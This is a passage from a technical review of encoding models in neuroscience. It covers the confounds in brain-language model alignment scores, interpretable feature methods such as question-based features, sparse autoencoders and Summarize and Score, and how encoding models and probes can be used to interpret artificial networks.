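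More recent results give reasons to doubt that step. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that transformer activations significantly predicted fMRI responses to stories in Mandarin, English and French, in language areas, several other parts of the cortex and structures below it. But the layers that predicted best were not the ones we would expect if next-word prediction explained the match. The study tested this explanation with surprisal, which measures how improbable each word is according to the network. Neither surprisal nor a measure of how much each layer compresses its information reproduced the way accuracy changed from layer to layer. The study suggests that the match comes mostly from word meanings, which a network could share with the brain without working in the same way.

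Another argument that the brain predicts upcoming words is that a word's features can predict neural activity recorded before the person hears the word. In *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed earlier recordings and dispute that this effect shows the brain activating words in advance. The journal's assessment describes their evidence as incomplete, so the question remains open.

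### Labeling parts of a network with brain areas

The same fitted models can support an inference in the other direction. If we already know what a brain area does, and a layer predicts that area, we might conclude that the layer contains the information the area processes. Toneva and Wehbe (2019), in *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing*, used recordings from eight people who read a chapter of a Harry Potter book, one word every half second. Their procedure has four steps:

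1. Use earlier experiments to assign functions to brain areas. One group of language areas responds both to disconnected words and to longer passages, while another group responds consistently only to longer passages.
2. Feed the chapter to a network and extract the activations of one layer, given a chosen number of recent words.
3. Fit a ridge regression from these activations to each voxel. Test it by checking whether its predictions can identify which of two stretches of held-out text the person was reading.
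4. Use the areas that the layer predicts to infer what the layer contains. If it predicts the second group of areas, for example, infer that it contains information about longer passages.

Toneva and Wehbe compared activations for the ten most recent words with embeddings of a single word. The ten-word activations from ELMo, BERT and Transformer-XL predicted parts of both groups of areas. USE, which averages the words of a passage into one vector, predicted the first group poorly and much less of the second. They concluded that USE's vectors lack information about the most recent words, which is consistent with averaging. Transformer-XL, which was designed for long contexts, was the only network whose predictions kept improving as the context grew longer.

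The main danger is reverse inference. A layer may predict an area that processes long passages because of something else the area does. Toneva and Wehbe therefore accept a label for what the layer represents only if the area's function in a similar task is well established, or if a named feature and the layer predict a shared part of the same recordings. They illustrated the second condition with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic field many times a second. The number of letters in a word and the word's ELMo embedding predicted a shared part of the signal over visual cortex, starting about 100 milliseconds after the word appeared. They concluded that the embedding contains information about word length.

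A probe, which predicts a feature directly from a network's activations, could have tested this without a brain scan. Toneva and Wehbe argue that brain recordings are useful for features that are hard to label, such as the overall meaning of a passage. But we also know least about how each brain area processes those features, so the method is most trustworthy for easily labeled features, which a probe can already test.

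They also tried to use brain recordings to improve a network. They replaced the learned attention in each of BERT's first six layers, one layer at a time, with uniform attention, which gives every word the same weight. This improved brain predictions for contexts of up to 25 words. They then tested the altered networks on 13 kinds of grammatical agreement, such as choosing between "is" and "are". They report significant improvements over the original on eight, but this counts whichever altered network did best on each task. Altering layer 6, for example, raised accuracy on seven tasks but lowered it on four. These results hint that brain recordings can guide changes to a network, but no single change improved BERT on every task.

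### Painting a network onto visual cortex

Yang, Gee and Shi (2024), in *Brain Decodes Deep Nets*, applied the idea to networks that process images. They used recordings from three people who viewed photographs, and their method learns four things for every voxel:

- which place in the picture to take activations from,
- how much weight to give each layer, with weights that add up to 1,
- how to balance activations for that place against activations for the whole picture,
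- and which of the network's learned features to use, through a set of linear weights.

The first three depend smoothly on the voxel's location in the brain, so neighboring voxels get similar selections. This reduces noise, but it also means that the map's smoothness is partly a product of the method. Yang and colleagues then color each voxel by the layer with the largest weight, and use the known functions of visual areas to interpret the layers.

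In CLIP, the network trained to match pictures with captions, early layers matched early visual areas and the last layer matched areas that respond to bodies and faces. In two other networks, one trained to assign category labels and the other, called SAM, trained to outline objects, the last layer matched intermediate visual areas. Yang and colleagues concluded that labeling and outlining are intermediate-level visual tasks. That conclusion needs more support, because the map shows only which of a network's layers predicts each area best. Training could have stripped the last layer of information that higher areas use, in which case it would match an intermediate area best without doing the same job.

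The researchers also measured how well the order of the layers matches the order of the visual areas. They assigned 0 to V1, 0.33 to V2 and V3, 0.66 to an area that responds to places, and 1 to an area that responds to bodies. They then fitted a line relating these values to the average depth of the layers each area selected. A slope of 1 would mean that V1 selects the first layer, the body area selects the last, and the others fall in between. CLIP had the highest slope, at 0.53. Networks with a more brain-like order also lost less of their earlier ability after further training on small datasets. The networks differ in other ways too, so the order of the layers may not be the cause.

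### Different networks with the same score

The overall accuracy of a network, often called its brain score, tells us little about this ordering. The following figures are from Yang and colleagues:

| Network | Training task | R² | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, large | match pictures with captions | 0.132 | 0.53 |
| MAE, huge | fill in hidden parts of pictures | 0.132 | 0.20 |
| ImageNet classifier, base | assign category labels | 0.121 | 0.39 |
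| SAM, huge | outline objects | 0.120 | 0.08 |

CLIP and MAE have the same R², but their layers match the visual areas in very different orders. This is possible because the encoding model can predict each voxel from any layer. A network can therefore score well if it contains the right information in any layer, even if it computes that information in a different order from the brain.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether the best score at least identifies the right network. They fitted linear transformations of 20 vision networks to 4.5 million human judgments about which of three objects was the odd one out. They then used each network in turn to simulate judgments and fitted all 20 to the simulated data. The best-fitting network wasn't always the one that had generated the data. The study used behavior instead of fMRI, but brain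 scores also depend on a fitted linear mapping, which can hide differences between networks in the same way.

Rankings can also change with the measure. *Only Brains Align with Brains*, presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, points out this problem and proposes a stricter test based on how brain areas relate to each other. For example, V4 resembles both V1 and the face area to some degree. If a layer corresponds to V4, it should resemble these and other areas about as much as V4 does. As the title suggests, current networks don't pass this test.

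### Untrained networks and shuffled data

Schrimpf and colleagues also found that untrained networks with random weights predicted brain activity surprisingly well. Some researchers speculated that the transformer architecture is itself brain-like. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the three datasets from Schrimpf's study and found simpler explanations.

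In the main dataset, people read passages of three or four sentences, and the scanner took one image after each sentence. Schrimpf and colleagues had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so sentences from one passage could end up in both. To measure the effect of this temporal leakage, described earlier, Feghhi and colleagues built features that contain no language. Each passage has its own features, with similar values for neighboring sentences, much like the ten-second stretches in our earlier example. With the random split, these features predicted the brain better than GPT2-XL did. They accounted for 82% of the variance that GPT2-XL predicted in the first of the dataset's two experiments and 63% in the second.

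The early and late layers of GPT2-XL predicted best with the random split, but the middle layers predicted best when the researchers held out whole passages. Across layers, scores from the two splits had a correlation of −0.93 in the first experiment and −0.76 in the second. A layer-to-region map based on the random split could therefore have been wrong about which layers predict best, as well as how accurately they predict.

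Feghhi and colleagues then held out whole passages and tested GPT2-XL with random weights. A sentence's length and its position in the passage accounted for at least 98% of the variance that this network predicted. Adding the network to these features did not significantly improve the prediction of any voxel, after correction for the number of voxels tested.

Random weights can encode sentence length because the researchers represented each sentence by adding up the activations for all its words. After the first layer's nonlinear step, these activations have a positive average. If the average is 0.2, a five-word sentence adds up to about 1 and a ten-word sentence to about 2. The activations also encode a sentence's position in the passage because GPT2-XL adds a fixed vector to its input at each position. Even if these vectors are random, they are the same for every passage, so the representations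 of all first sentences resemble each other. Earlier studies often used only the activations for the last word, so the explanation for sentence length doesn't directly apply to them.

### How much simple features explain

The trained version of GPT2-XL predicted more than the random one, but Feghhi and colleagues could account for most of that as well. They added features step by step and measured how much of the variance predicted by GPT2-XL the simpler model also predicted:

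| Features in the simpler model | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| + fixed word embeddings | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| + word senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| + sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

Each word's fixed embedding is the same in every sentence, although the researchers first replaced pronouns with the nouns they refer to, a step that made little difference. The features for sentence structure are less independent of GPT2-XL, because they are averages of a language model's activations over 100 sentences with the same structure.

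This overlap doesn't prove that the voxels respond to the simple features. But if fixed word embeddings and sentence position predict nearly as well as GPT2-XL, its success on these data is weak evidence that the brain combines words the way GPT2-XL does. The predictions were also poor in absolute terms, with an average R² of about 0.03 for GPT2-XL.

The other two datasets gave similar results. In ECoG recordings from people reading eight-word sentences, each word's position in the sentence accounted for 82% of the variance that GPT2-XL predicted. Activity that builds up over a sentence could reflect the construction of its meaning, but predicting it requires little more than counting words. In fMRI recordings of people listening to stories, GPT2-XL didn't significantly predict activity in any of the 60 brain regions once the researchers held out whole stories.

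Larger datasets can contain similar artifacts. Antonello and colleagues gave their networks up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of context. The context is shorter near the start of a story, so the activations differ depending on how recently the scan began. The signal in some voxels drifts during the first minute or so of a scan, and an encoding model can learn to predict this drift. This inflated scores by up to 20%, mostly in areas that process the sound of speech, so the researchers excluded the first 100 seconds of each test story.

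*Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi et al., 2025) extended the criticism to more models and datasets. Position and word rate (the number of words per unit of time) predicted brain activity about as well as trained language models did, and fully accounted for the predictions of untrained ones. The way researchers extract activations could also favor one type of network over another.

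### Replies and stricter controls

Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that many studies avoid these problems. In his review of the preprint (*Open reviews*, 2025), Nastase likewise describes the random splits as a mistake in one thread of papers. Jain and Huth, for example, tested their models on a story they hadn't used for fitting. Their wrong-context tests also left word rate and position in the story unchanged, so those features can't easily explain why the predictions got worse.

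Feghhi and colleagues note that none of the datasets they analyzed had a large amount of data per person. Complex features need more data to fit, so the gap between GPT2-XL and simple features might be much wider with 20 hours of recordings than with a few hundred sentences.

A network's training language can affect which listeners' brain activity it predicts best. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) used fMRI from 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. The pattern of which languages' listeners were easier to predict reversed between LLaMA-2-7B, trained mainly on English, and Baichuan2-7B, which has the same architecture but was trained mainly on Chinese. Word rate and position don't depend on a network's training, so they can't explain the reversal, but better embeddings for single Chinese words could. Parra (2026), in *Neural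 Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, similarly found that the correlations between networks and fMRI were specific to networks trained on human language. They remained after reducing the number of dimensions, so they don't simply result from having many features.

Jia (2026), in *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, applied much stricter controls to eight language models. The recordings were from electrodes inside the skull and from MEG, made while people watched films or listened to speech. Many of the models' activations predicted held-out recordings or improved on basic features such as word rate. But features can do that without containing anything specific to a trained language model, so Jia compared the real activations with several kinds of substitute:

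- random features with the same number of dimensions,
- random features that change as slowly as the real ones,
- real activations shifted in time,
- and activations computed after shuffling the words or reversing the context.

To pass, a network had to beat both the basic features and the best of these substitutes. In the two datasets recorded with electrodes inside the skull, 67 of 432 combinations of network, layer and measure (about 16%) passed. Averages for individual participants showed an advantage in some places but not consistently.

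Jia also tested stronger claims. The pattern of a network's scores across electrodes and sensors didn't resemble the brain's own pattern any better than the best substitute's did. Removing a quantity such as surprisal from the activations often changed the predictions, but the effect wasn't specific enough to show that the match depended on that quantity.

The 16% doesn't measure how much of the brain resembles a language model. The 432 combinations share participants and recordings, so they aren't independent tests. Choosing the best of several noisy substitutes also inflates its score, which may hide some real advantages. The largest network had only 1.7 billion parameters, well below the size that worked best for Antonello and colleagues. Applying the same controls to a 30-billion-parameter network and 20 hours of fMRI per person would be a fairer test of the best current predictions.

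## Can an encoding model say in words what a voxel responds to?

A voxel's weights on category labels roughly describe what it responds to, but no one can interpret its weights on thousands of language model activations. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) note in *Interpreting brain responses to language with sparse features from language models* that critics see encoding models built on such activations as relating one black box to another.

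Some researchers replace the activations with interpretable features. Others keep the activations and use a language model to describe what the fitted model responds to. Both approaches produce claims like "this voxel responds to food preparation", which researchers can test by writing new stories about cooking and scanning people again.

### Yes-or-no questions as features

A language model can label stories much as people labeled the film clips by hand. Benara, Singh and colleagues, in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings for Language Neuroscience by Asking LLMs Questions*, built their features and encoding models as follows:

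1. GPT-4 wrote 674 questions about text, such as "Does the input mention time?"
2. For each word in a story, two smaller language models answered every question about the ten words leading up to it.
3. Each question became one feature, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, averaged over the two models.
4. Ridge regression linked these features to fMRI recordings from three people, who had each listened to more than 20 hours of stories.

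On two held-out stories, the correlation between predictions and measurements averaged 0.116, which is low partly because the average includes many voxels that hardly respond to stories. Benara and colleagues report that the questions predicted responses 26% better than the 985 word features from the story experiment and 7% worse than the best LLaMA language model. The 26% may be too high, because in another comparison in the paper the questions did only 18% better than the word features (0.114 against 0.097). A model with only 29 questions also did better than the 985 word features, but only slightly (0.122 against 0.118), and that result comes from one participant.

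Singh, Antonello and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience*, reduced a similar list of 606 questions to 35. The 35-question model predicted brain responses 12% better on average than LLaMA's activations. They tested it on eight people, five of whom had played no part in choosing the questions.

In *Open reviews*, Nastase doubts that the questions' lead over LLaMA means much. LLaMA predicted clearly better in one of the three original participants. In another, the questions' lead disappeared when the comparison used all the voxels instead of 100 principal components of the recordings. LLaMA also received only ten words of context, to match the questions. This limit may have hurt LLaMA only slightly, since lengthening the context soon stopped helping in the study by Jain and Huth.

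Percentages can also make small differences look large. With only five stories for fitting, the 35-question model outperformed the best competing model by 43%, but Nastase roughly estimates from the plot that the correlation rose from about 0.015 to about 0.025. A model with 35 features is also easier to fit than one with thousands, whether or not its features are interpretable, so Nastase suggests reducing LLaMA's activations to 35 features for comparison. The evidence supports his more modest conclusion that the questions predict about as well as LLaMA and are easier to interpret.

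Singh and colleagues tested that interpretation by scanning one participant while presenting new stories. Each paragraph emphasized one of the 35 questions, for example by mentioning many locations. Across the cortex, a question's weights correlated with the responses to its paragraphs at an average of 0.16. In the best-predicted 1% of voxels, the average was 0.43 and 8 of the 35 correlations were significant. The researchers also compared the weights with Neurosynth, a database that combines published fMRI results. Of the 27 questions with a matching keyword, 26 had positive correlations, but the average was only 0.17. The weight maps therefore show roughly where responses to a topic are strong, but they are unreliable for single voxels.

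Readable features can still give a misleading explanation. In people who were only listening, visual areas had positive weights for questions about texture and introspection, and it isn't clear what this means. Nastase also points out that rotated combinations of the 35 features would predict equally well, so interpreting the weights risks the feature fallacy described earlier.

The method also depends on accurate answers from the language model, since a feature called "mentions a location" is misleading if the answers are wrong. The questions worked less well on recordings from electrodes on the brain. Nastase notes that on their own they were among the weakest models in the comparison, though they roughly matched GPT-2 XL at many time lags when combined with features that describe the sound of speech.

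### Sparse features from inside a language model

A list of questions is limited to those that a person or GPT-4 comes up with. Lepori and colleagues instead looked for interpretable features inside a language model with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to reconstruct an activation vector from a few learned directions. Many of these directions correspond to something recognizable, such as text about scenery. The first half of the SAE computes how strongly each direction is present, and a voxel model can use these strengths as features. A later section explains how SAEs relate to encoding models of the network itself.

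They used one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2b. It has 2,304 activations per token, which their best SAE converted into about 32,000 features. They averaged each feature over a sentence and added the sentence's average surprisal as a measure of how hard it is to process. Eight people had listened to 200 sentences, three times each, in a 7-tesla scanner. For each voxel, lasso regression selected a few SAE features, and ridge regression then refitted them with surprisal. The models used an average of 18 SAE features per voxel and predicted nearly as well as models with all 2,304 activations.

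Earlier work on the same recordings found two main patterns in the voxels' responses, and human ratings of the sentences linked one to processing difficulty and the other to whether a sentence was abstract or concrete. Lepori and colleagues chose voxels that followed these patterns and checked whether the new features led to the same interpretation. For voxels that responded most to difficult sentences, surprisal alone predicted as well as the full model. For voxels that preferred abstract sentences, the SAE features improved the predictions. A feature for scenery had a negative weight in 156 of these 160 voxels, and a feature for informal talk about emotions and relationships had a positive weight in 144. This is good evidence that the method can recover a known interpretation, but it doesn't independently confirm that interpretation because the recordings were the same.

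The researchers then examined 160 voxels that responded reliably to the sentences but followed neither pattern. In 32 of them, the features selected for one voxel also predicted the others, with the same signs. These voxels had positive weights for features related to people's actions, relationships and pronouns. The researchers fixed ten features and their signs, then searched another 1,490 voxels across the left hemisphere for the same profile.

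Many of the matching voxels were near the left temporoparietal junction, a region associated with reasoning about other people's thoughts. In the five participants who had more than three matching voxels, 143 of 178 (80%) were inside the region's boundaries on a standard map. Among voxels that the ten features predicted well but with different signs, only 20 of 86 (23%) were inside. The researchers didn't use location to choose the voxels, so their selection method is unlikely to explain the clustering. However, three of the eight participants didn't clearly show the pattern, and no one had used a separate task to locate this region in the participants. All eight heard the same 200 sentences, so a peculiarity of the sentences about people could have skewed all eight sets of models.

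The names of SAE features also need checking, because people assign them by reading the text that activates each feature most strongly. One of the two features most often selected by the models of language areas measures only the number of tokens in a sentence. It is active on the first token, so its average over a sentence falls as the number of tokens rises. A value of 10 on the first token and 0 elsewhere averages to 1.25 over eight tokens and 1 over ten. All the sentences had the same number of words, so extra tokens usually came from rare words that the language model splits into pieces.

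Models of the language areas relied heavily on the first 128 SAE features, which capture the most general information in the layer. Lepori and colleagues see this as a correspondence between the brain and the language model, but acknowledge that the result could also arise because each voxel combines so many neurons that fMRI misses more specific tuning.

### Describing a fitted model with Summarize and Score

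Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, keep the unreadable features and describe the model's output instead. Their method, Summarize and Score, works on any function that takes text and returns a number, which they call a text module. A fitted voxel model is a text module because it returns a predicted response. A part of a language model that returns an activation is one too. The method has four steps:

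1. Run the module on the three-word phrases in a large collection of text and find the 50 with the highest outputs.
2. Give 30 of these phrases, chosen at random, to a language model and ask what they have in common. This produces five candidate descriptions.
3. For each candidate, have the language model write ten sentences that fit the description and ten that don't.
4. Subtract the module's average output for the second ten sentences from its average for the first ten, and keep the candidate with the largest difference.

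For example, one voxel model gave high outputs for phrases about sliced cucumber, cut apples and sauteed shiitake, and the method gave it the description "food preparation". The score is the difference from step 4 divided by the standard deviation of the module's outputs on the text collection. If the outputs average 0.5 for sentences that fit the description and 0.1 for the others, and the standard deviation is 0.2, the score is 2.

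The researchers tested the method on 54 artificial modules, each built to respond to a known topic. Summarize and Score found the right topic 88% of the time, compared with 75% when they skipped the scoring. Accuracy fell to 67% when the phrases came from a collection about a different topic, and to 68% when they added noise to the modules' outputs. Some wrong answers were too vague, such as "language" for a module that responds to ungrammatical text.

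They then applied the method to BERT and to the brain. In BERT, the modules were learned directions similar to SAE features. The automatic descriptions scored 1.6 on average, compared with 1.0 for human-written descriptions of the same directions, and they scored higher in 61% of cases. This comparison is biased toward the automatic descriptions because the method chooses the candidate with the highest score. Descriptions of 1,500 well-predicted voxels from three people who had listened to stories scored 1.27 on average. The voxel descriptions concerned social or physical topics more often than the BERT descriptions did.

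A high score in BERT shows that the learned direction is more active for text that fits the description, because the module being described is the direction itself. For a voxel, the module is a model fitted to noisy recordings, so a high score shows only that the description fits the model. If the model is wrong about the voxel, the description will probably be wrong too.

For both systems, the method describes only the strongest responses, and three-word phrases can't reveal a preference that depends on a longer passage. A single description also works badly for a voxel that responds to several unrelated things.

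### Testing the descriptions with new stories

Tuckute and Fedorenko (2023) fitted an encoding model to fMRI responses to 1,000 sentences, using features from a GPT model, and then used it to search for new sentences that should increase or reduce activity in the language areas. According to *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (Antonello, Singh and colleagues, 2024), the chosen sentences did change activity across the language network as a whole. But finding effective sentences doesn't identify what they have in common.

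Antonello and colleagues tested verbal descriptions instead. They used a procedure like Summarize and Score to describe 17 well-predicted voxels in each of three people. A language model then wrote stories in which each paragraph focused on one voxel's description, and the same three people read the stories in the scanner.

If a description is right, the voxel should respond more to its own paragraph than to the others. This happened in 41 of the 51 voxels, whereas useless descriptions would succeed about half the time by chance. The average effect was about 0.2 standard deviations and was significant in all three people. The researchers estimated that the largest possible effect was between 0.4 and 0.7 for most voxels. The descriptions therefore captured part of what drives many of the voxels, but far from all of it.

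They also tested descriptions of larger areas, and the table counts significant results.

| Test | Areas tested | Areas that responded as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the response of a known region | 8 | 8 |
| Increase the response of one place area more than the other two | 3 | 2 |
| Increase the response of a small prefrontal area, one participant | 73 | 47 |
| Increase the response of a small prefrontal area, another participant | 128 | 21 |

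The success rate in prefrontal cortex was 64% in one participant and 16% in the other. The researchers had already discarded areas whose descriptions seemed unstable, so a description that passes this check can still often fail when tested in the brain.

Of the three place areas, the text that increased activity in the parahippocampal place area more than in the other two was about unappetizing foods. That topic effectively distinguishes the area from the other two, but it hardly describes what the area mainly responds to.

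Antonello and colleagues also investigated why some single-voxel descriptions failed. The paragraphs matched their descriptions, and the encoding models predicted stronger responses to them, so they concluded that the failures came mostly from the encoding models. Descriptions worked better for voxels where encoding models based on LLaMA and OPT ranked phrases similarly. Researchers can check this agreement before running another scan.

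Even a successful test doesn't show that the description is worded correctly. One voxel's description was "birthdays", but the researchers think the voxel more likely responds to something broader, such as social gatherings. A story about a wedding would help distinguish the two. Many voxels also responded to paragraphs written for voxels with related descriptions. A paragraph about cooking differs from one about emotions in many ways, including how many concrete objects it mentions, so a stronger response to it could have several causes.

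### Testing visual models with new images

For vision, researchers can generate a stimulus directly from the fitted model. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) fitted voxel models to recordings of people watching film clips. The features were about 78,000 numbers per frame from Inception V3, an image-recognition network. To make an image for a voxel, they started with random noise. At each of 2,500 steps, they calculated how changing each pixel would change the predicted response, then adjusted the pixels to increase that response. Machine learning researchers developed this technique, called activation maximization, to visualize what units in a network respond to.

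The method produces a picture, so someone still has to describe in words what the voxel responds to. Images for voxels in face areas contained eyes and mouths, while images for V2 voxels had high-contrast patches in the expected part of the picture. Shinkle and Lescroart judged these single-voxel images only by eye, but they used the scanner to test images made for five whole regions.

In each of two people, four of the five regions responded most strongly to the images made for them. The difference was significant for three regions in one person but only for the face area in the other. The researchers then used the models of four people to make images and showed these to four new people. V3, the face area and a body area responded significantly more to their own images. The face area was the only region with a significant result in every test.

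Grosbard, Geva and Yovel (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Encoding Reveals Fine-Grained Functional Selectivity in Human Visual Cortex*, try to describe single voxels in words. They modeled 83,071 voxels from four people who had each seen about 10,000 photographs. The features came from LLaVA, a language model that also takes images and represents each one as a sequence of vectors. Their mapping isn't linear, because an attention step determines how much each vector contributes to a voxel's predicted response.

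For each voxel and photograph, they found the 50 vectors that contributed most to the prediction. They translated each vector into the ten words in LLaVA's vocabulary that fit it best, and another language model summarized the resulting 500 words in a short sentence. They then combined the results from several photographs into a profile of the voxel. Within one face area, one voxel's profile emphasized uniforms and people seen through windows, another's hair, glasses and hats, and a third's close-ups of animal faces.

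The descriptions were tested by using an image generator to add the described content to photographs or remove it. Adding the content raised the predicted response, and removing it lowered the response. Adding content from a voxel's overall profile had a larger effect than adding content identified from a single photograph.

But these tests didn't measure anyone's brain responses. The model that produced the descriptions also predicted the responses to the edited images, so the tests can't show where the model is wrong about the brain. Grosbard and colleagues acknowledge that their causal evidence applies only to the model. The predictions may also be less accurate for edited images than for ordinary photographs, since Antonello and colleagues found that their models predicted responses to unusual text less well. Researchers would have to show people the edited photographs in a scanner to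 find out whether one voxel responds more strongly to glasses and hats while another in the same area responds more strongly to animal faces.

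## Why might the same method interpret a machine learning model?

Many of the encoding models described so far use a neural network's activations to predict brain responses. We can also make the network itself the system under study, and predict its activations from features whose meaning we know. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), a survey of neuroscience methods that could help to explain networks, notes that few researchers do this. Most use probes, which predict features from activations. The argument for using encoding models is:

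1. A network, like a brain, turns inputs into many measurable responses through a nonlinear process.
2. We can write a hypothesis about what the network represents as a feature space.
3. We can fit a linear map from those features to the activations and score its predictions on new inputs.
4. The feature space that predicts better is therefore the better account of what the network represents.

Most of the difficulties lie in moving from better prediction to a better account.

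### Why study a network by experiment?

Predicting brain activity accurately is an achievement even when nobody understands the features used. But anyone who has a network's weights can already predict every activation perfectly by running the network, so predicting activations from features is useful only if the features are easier to understand than the activations. Features from a second language model might predict the first model's activations very well, but we would then have to explain the second model too.

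Researchers can know all of a model's weights without knowing what they do. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, a 2026 essay in The Transmitter, contrasts language models with traditional computational models of the brain, which researchers build to test a particular mechanism. A language model acquires its mechanisms during training, and nobody knows in advance what they are. The essay therefore compares language models to mice and fruit flies, which neuroscientists also have to study by experiment.

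Its main example is that language models trained only on text can predict activity in auditory cortex. Words with more letters usually have more speech sounds, so a network can make this prediction from word length without any information about sound. When the researchers removed information about word length from a language model, it could no longer predict activity in auditory cortex. They suspected word length only because auditory cortex is well understood, and a similar confound could go unnoticed in a less familiar brain area.

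The essay's aim is to learn about the brain, so it also recommends training language models further on brain recordings to make them more like the brain. The argument for encoding models of networks applies to any system whose inputs we can describe and whose responses we can measure, whether or not it resembles the brain.

### What changes in a network

| | fMRI | Artificial network |
|---|---|---|
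| What goes in | A stimulus, such as a film | An input, such as a picture or a text |
| What the model predicts | The BOLD signal of a voxel, which combines several hundred thousand neurons | The activation of one unit |
| Delay | About 4–6 seconds to the peak | None |
| Response to a repeated input | Varies because of noise | Stays the same |
| Best possible R² | The noise ceiling, estimated from repeats | 1, with no noise ceiling |
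| Amount of data | Hours of scanning per person | As many inputs as we can afford to run |
| Access | An indirect signal from mixed neurons | Every unit and every weight |
| Interventions | Difficult and imprecise | Exact changes to any activation |

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, but a given text still produces the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences.

In fMRI, a low score may reflect a voxel's low noise ceiling. A network's activations have no measurement noise, so if our features explain 30% of a unit's variance, the other 70% depends on something about the input that our model doesn't capture. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* describes this as the main promise of encoding models. We can fit a layer with all the features we know it contains and measure how much variance is still unexplained.

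A linear encoding model can leave variance unexplained even when it has the right features. Suppose a unit computes exactly the quantity we chose as our feature, then replaces negative values with zero. If the feature has a normal distribution centered on zero, the best linear prediction of the unit's output has an R² of only 0.73. The other 27% of the variance is unexplained because the mapping is linear. Here we could avoid the problem by predicting the unit's value before it replaces the negative values, but most nonlinearities are harder to undo.

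Plentiful data also make statistical significance nearly useless, since with a million independent inputs even a correlation of 0.01 is ten standard errors from zero. More usefully, we can write inputs, such as long words with few sounds, that break correlations between features, and test them without new brain scans. We still have to choose the inputs well, because an encoding model that predicts activations for news articles may fail on computer code.

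### Probes and encoding models answer different questions

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, distinguish two choices in relating features to activations. The first is direction, which is whether the model predicts features from activations or activations from features. The second is expressivity, which is how complicated a mapping the model can learn. They call models in both directions probes, but this report uses "probe" in its usual sense, to mean a decoding model.

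Direction matters because a probe can filter out activity unrelated to its feature. Suppose we want to test if a layer of 1,000 units represents whether a sentence is a question, and half of our sentences are questions. A question raises every unit's activation by 0.1, and any other sentence lowers it by 0.1. Other properties of the sentence also make each unit's activation vary, independently of the other units, with a standard deviation of 1.

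A probe can average the 1,000 activations, which cancels out most of the unrelated variation. The result has a mean of +0.1 for questions and −0.1 for other sentences, with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so the probe classifies about 99.9% of sentences correctly. An encoding model that predicts each unit's activation from whether the sentence is a question has an R² of 0.01/1.01, or about 1%. The layer therefore contains almost perfect information about whether a sentence is a question, even though about 99% of the variance in its activity is unrelated to that distinction.

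We can also get the probe from the encoding model. Naselaris and colleagues point out that deriving the best decoder from an encoding model is straightforward, while the reverse is much harder. The derivation uses Bayes' rule:

p(feature | activations) ∝ p(activations | feature) × p(feature)

In the example, the encoding model has a weight of 0.1 for each unit and leaves a variance of 1 unexplained. If the unexplained part is Gaussian, the log odds that a sentence is a question are 0.2 times the sum of the activations. We should guess "question" when that sum is positive, which is the same rule as averaging. But we can't tell from the rule alone whether questions change each activation by 0.1 or by 10.

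A probe can also give large weights to units that don't represent the feature it decodes. Suppose unit A's activation is the sum of a question signal and a topic signal, while unit B's is the topic signal alone. The best probe for questions subtracts B from A to remove the topic signal, so B's weight is as large in magnitude as A's, even though B has no question signal. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe the same effect in voxels, where a decoder uses one voxel to cancel noise in another. Networks have no measurement noise, but their units share variation caused by other features. If questions and topics are uncorrelated, an encoding model would give B a weight of zero for questions.

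None of this makes encoding models better for every purpose. Ivanova and colleagues recommend choosing the direction and expressivity to suit the goal:

| Goal | Direction | How flexible the mapping should be |
|---|---|---|
| Test whether a feature is predictable at all | Activations to features | No limit |
| Compare feature spaces | Features to activations | No fixed limit, but too much flexibility can hide differences |
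| Choose what to change in an intervention | Either | No fixed limit |
| Test whether later layers could easily use a feature | Activations to features | Similar to what those layers can compute |
| Discover how the network organizes features | Either | Simple, because the form of the mapping is the hypothesis |

Researchers who want to intervene on a feature can use an encoding model to find single units that respond strongly to it, but a probe is more useful if information about the feature is spread across a layer.

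A probe with unlimited flexibility can't show where in a network a feature emerges. If each layer receives input only from the one before, a later layer can't contain information about the network's input that the earlier layers lacked. A powerful enough probe could therefore decode from the first layer anything we can decode from the last, just as it could decode faces from the retina.

### When the probe learns the task itself

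Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much of a probe's success comes from the probe instead of the activations. Their probes used activations from ELMo, a language network, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. "Dog", for example, might always count as a preposition. Because the labels are random, a probe has to memorize each word's label.

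Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A selective probe predicts real parts of speech well and randomly assigned ones badly.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

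The large nonlinear probe was only 0.1 percentage points better than the linear one on the real labels, but 21.6 points better on the random ones. Its small advantage may therefore come from a greater capacity to memorize. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a probe during training. It was a popular way to limit a probe's complexity, but it didn't reliably help.

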